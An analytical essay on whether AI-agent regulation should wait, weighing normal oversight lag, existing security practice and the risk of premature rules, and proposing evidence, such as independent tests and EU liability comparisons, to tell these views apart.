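Even if oversight normally lags behind deployment, that does not mean companies should accept the delay for AI agents. Attackers exploited SQL injection for more than ten years before it declined, even though it had a complete fix, and prompt injection has no such fix. Agents can also act on other people's systems, so early mistakes harm people besides those who adopt the agents.

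### Would known good practice be enough?

Another view is that organisations already know what to do and fail to do it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more attacks by people using AI agents since September. The agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' agents work faster and search more thoroughly, so in minutes they find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head, Richard Horne, says organisations have tolerated such vulnerabilities "for far too long".

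If the same is true of attacks on deployed agents, familiar measures such as short-lived credentials and narrow permissions would protect against most of them, and organisations would hardly need new theories of oversight.

However, the NCSC was describing attacks carried out with AI, which mostly hit ordinary computer systems, so its finding doesn't show that the same practices would stop most attacks on agents. Good practice doesn't enable an agent to tell a misleading email from an honest one when it has to rely on the email's contents. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", so even the NCSC's advice on ordinary systems may need to change.

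This view also does not explain why companies fail to take the right measures, if those measures are well known. The reason could be that the costs fall on the wrong parties or that it is unclear who is responsible.

### Could early rules set the wrong standards?

A third view holds that some delay in regulation is useful. The term "AI agent" still has no settled definition, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that common identity standards assume software that behaves more predictably than agents do. A law written now might require measures that seem sensible but do little. For example, a lawmaker could easily have required agents to check one another's work, which did not reliably make teams of agents safer in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. Companies would then have had to pay for an ineffective measure, and might have stopped looking for a better one once they had complied.

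This is a strong argument against prescribing a particular design. It is much weaker against duties to keep records, name a responsible person or report serious incidents, which would produce some of the evidence that lawmakers lack. While lawmakers wait, companies build their products and habits around whatever is cheapest, and changing them later may be expensive.

### Evidence that would tell these views apart

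These views can all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The delay is normal for a young technology | The same products gain records and stop controls over the years, even without new laws | Products that have been on sale for years still lack them |
| Known good practice is enough | In a random sample of attacks on deployed agents, most victims had left out a standard measure that would have stopped the attack | Many attacks succeed although the victims had taken the standard measures |
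| Early rules set the wrong standards | Companies under detailed rules spend more on oversight but do no better in independent tests than similar companies elsewhere | They do clearly better in the same tests |

Independent tests would be a better measure than reported incidents, which can rise simply because companies start keeping records.

Europe's new product liability rules let individuals, but not businesses, claim compensation, which offers a chance to test how much it matters who pays for the harm agents cause. If liability matters, vendors should improve safeguards faster on consumer agents in Europe than on comparable business agents, whereas both should improve at a similar pace if agents are simply maturing. The comparison won't be clean, because many vendors sell the same product to both groups and the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems will affect some business agents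 from December 2027. Researchers would therefore need to measure both kinds of product now and repeat the measurements within about a year.
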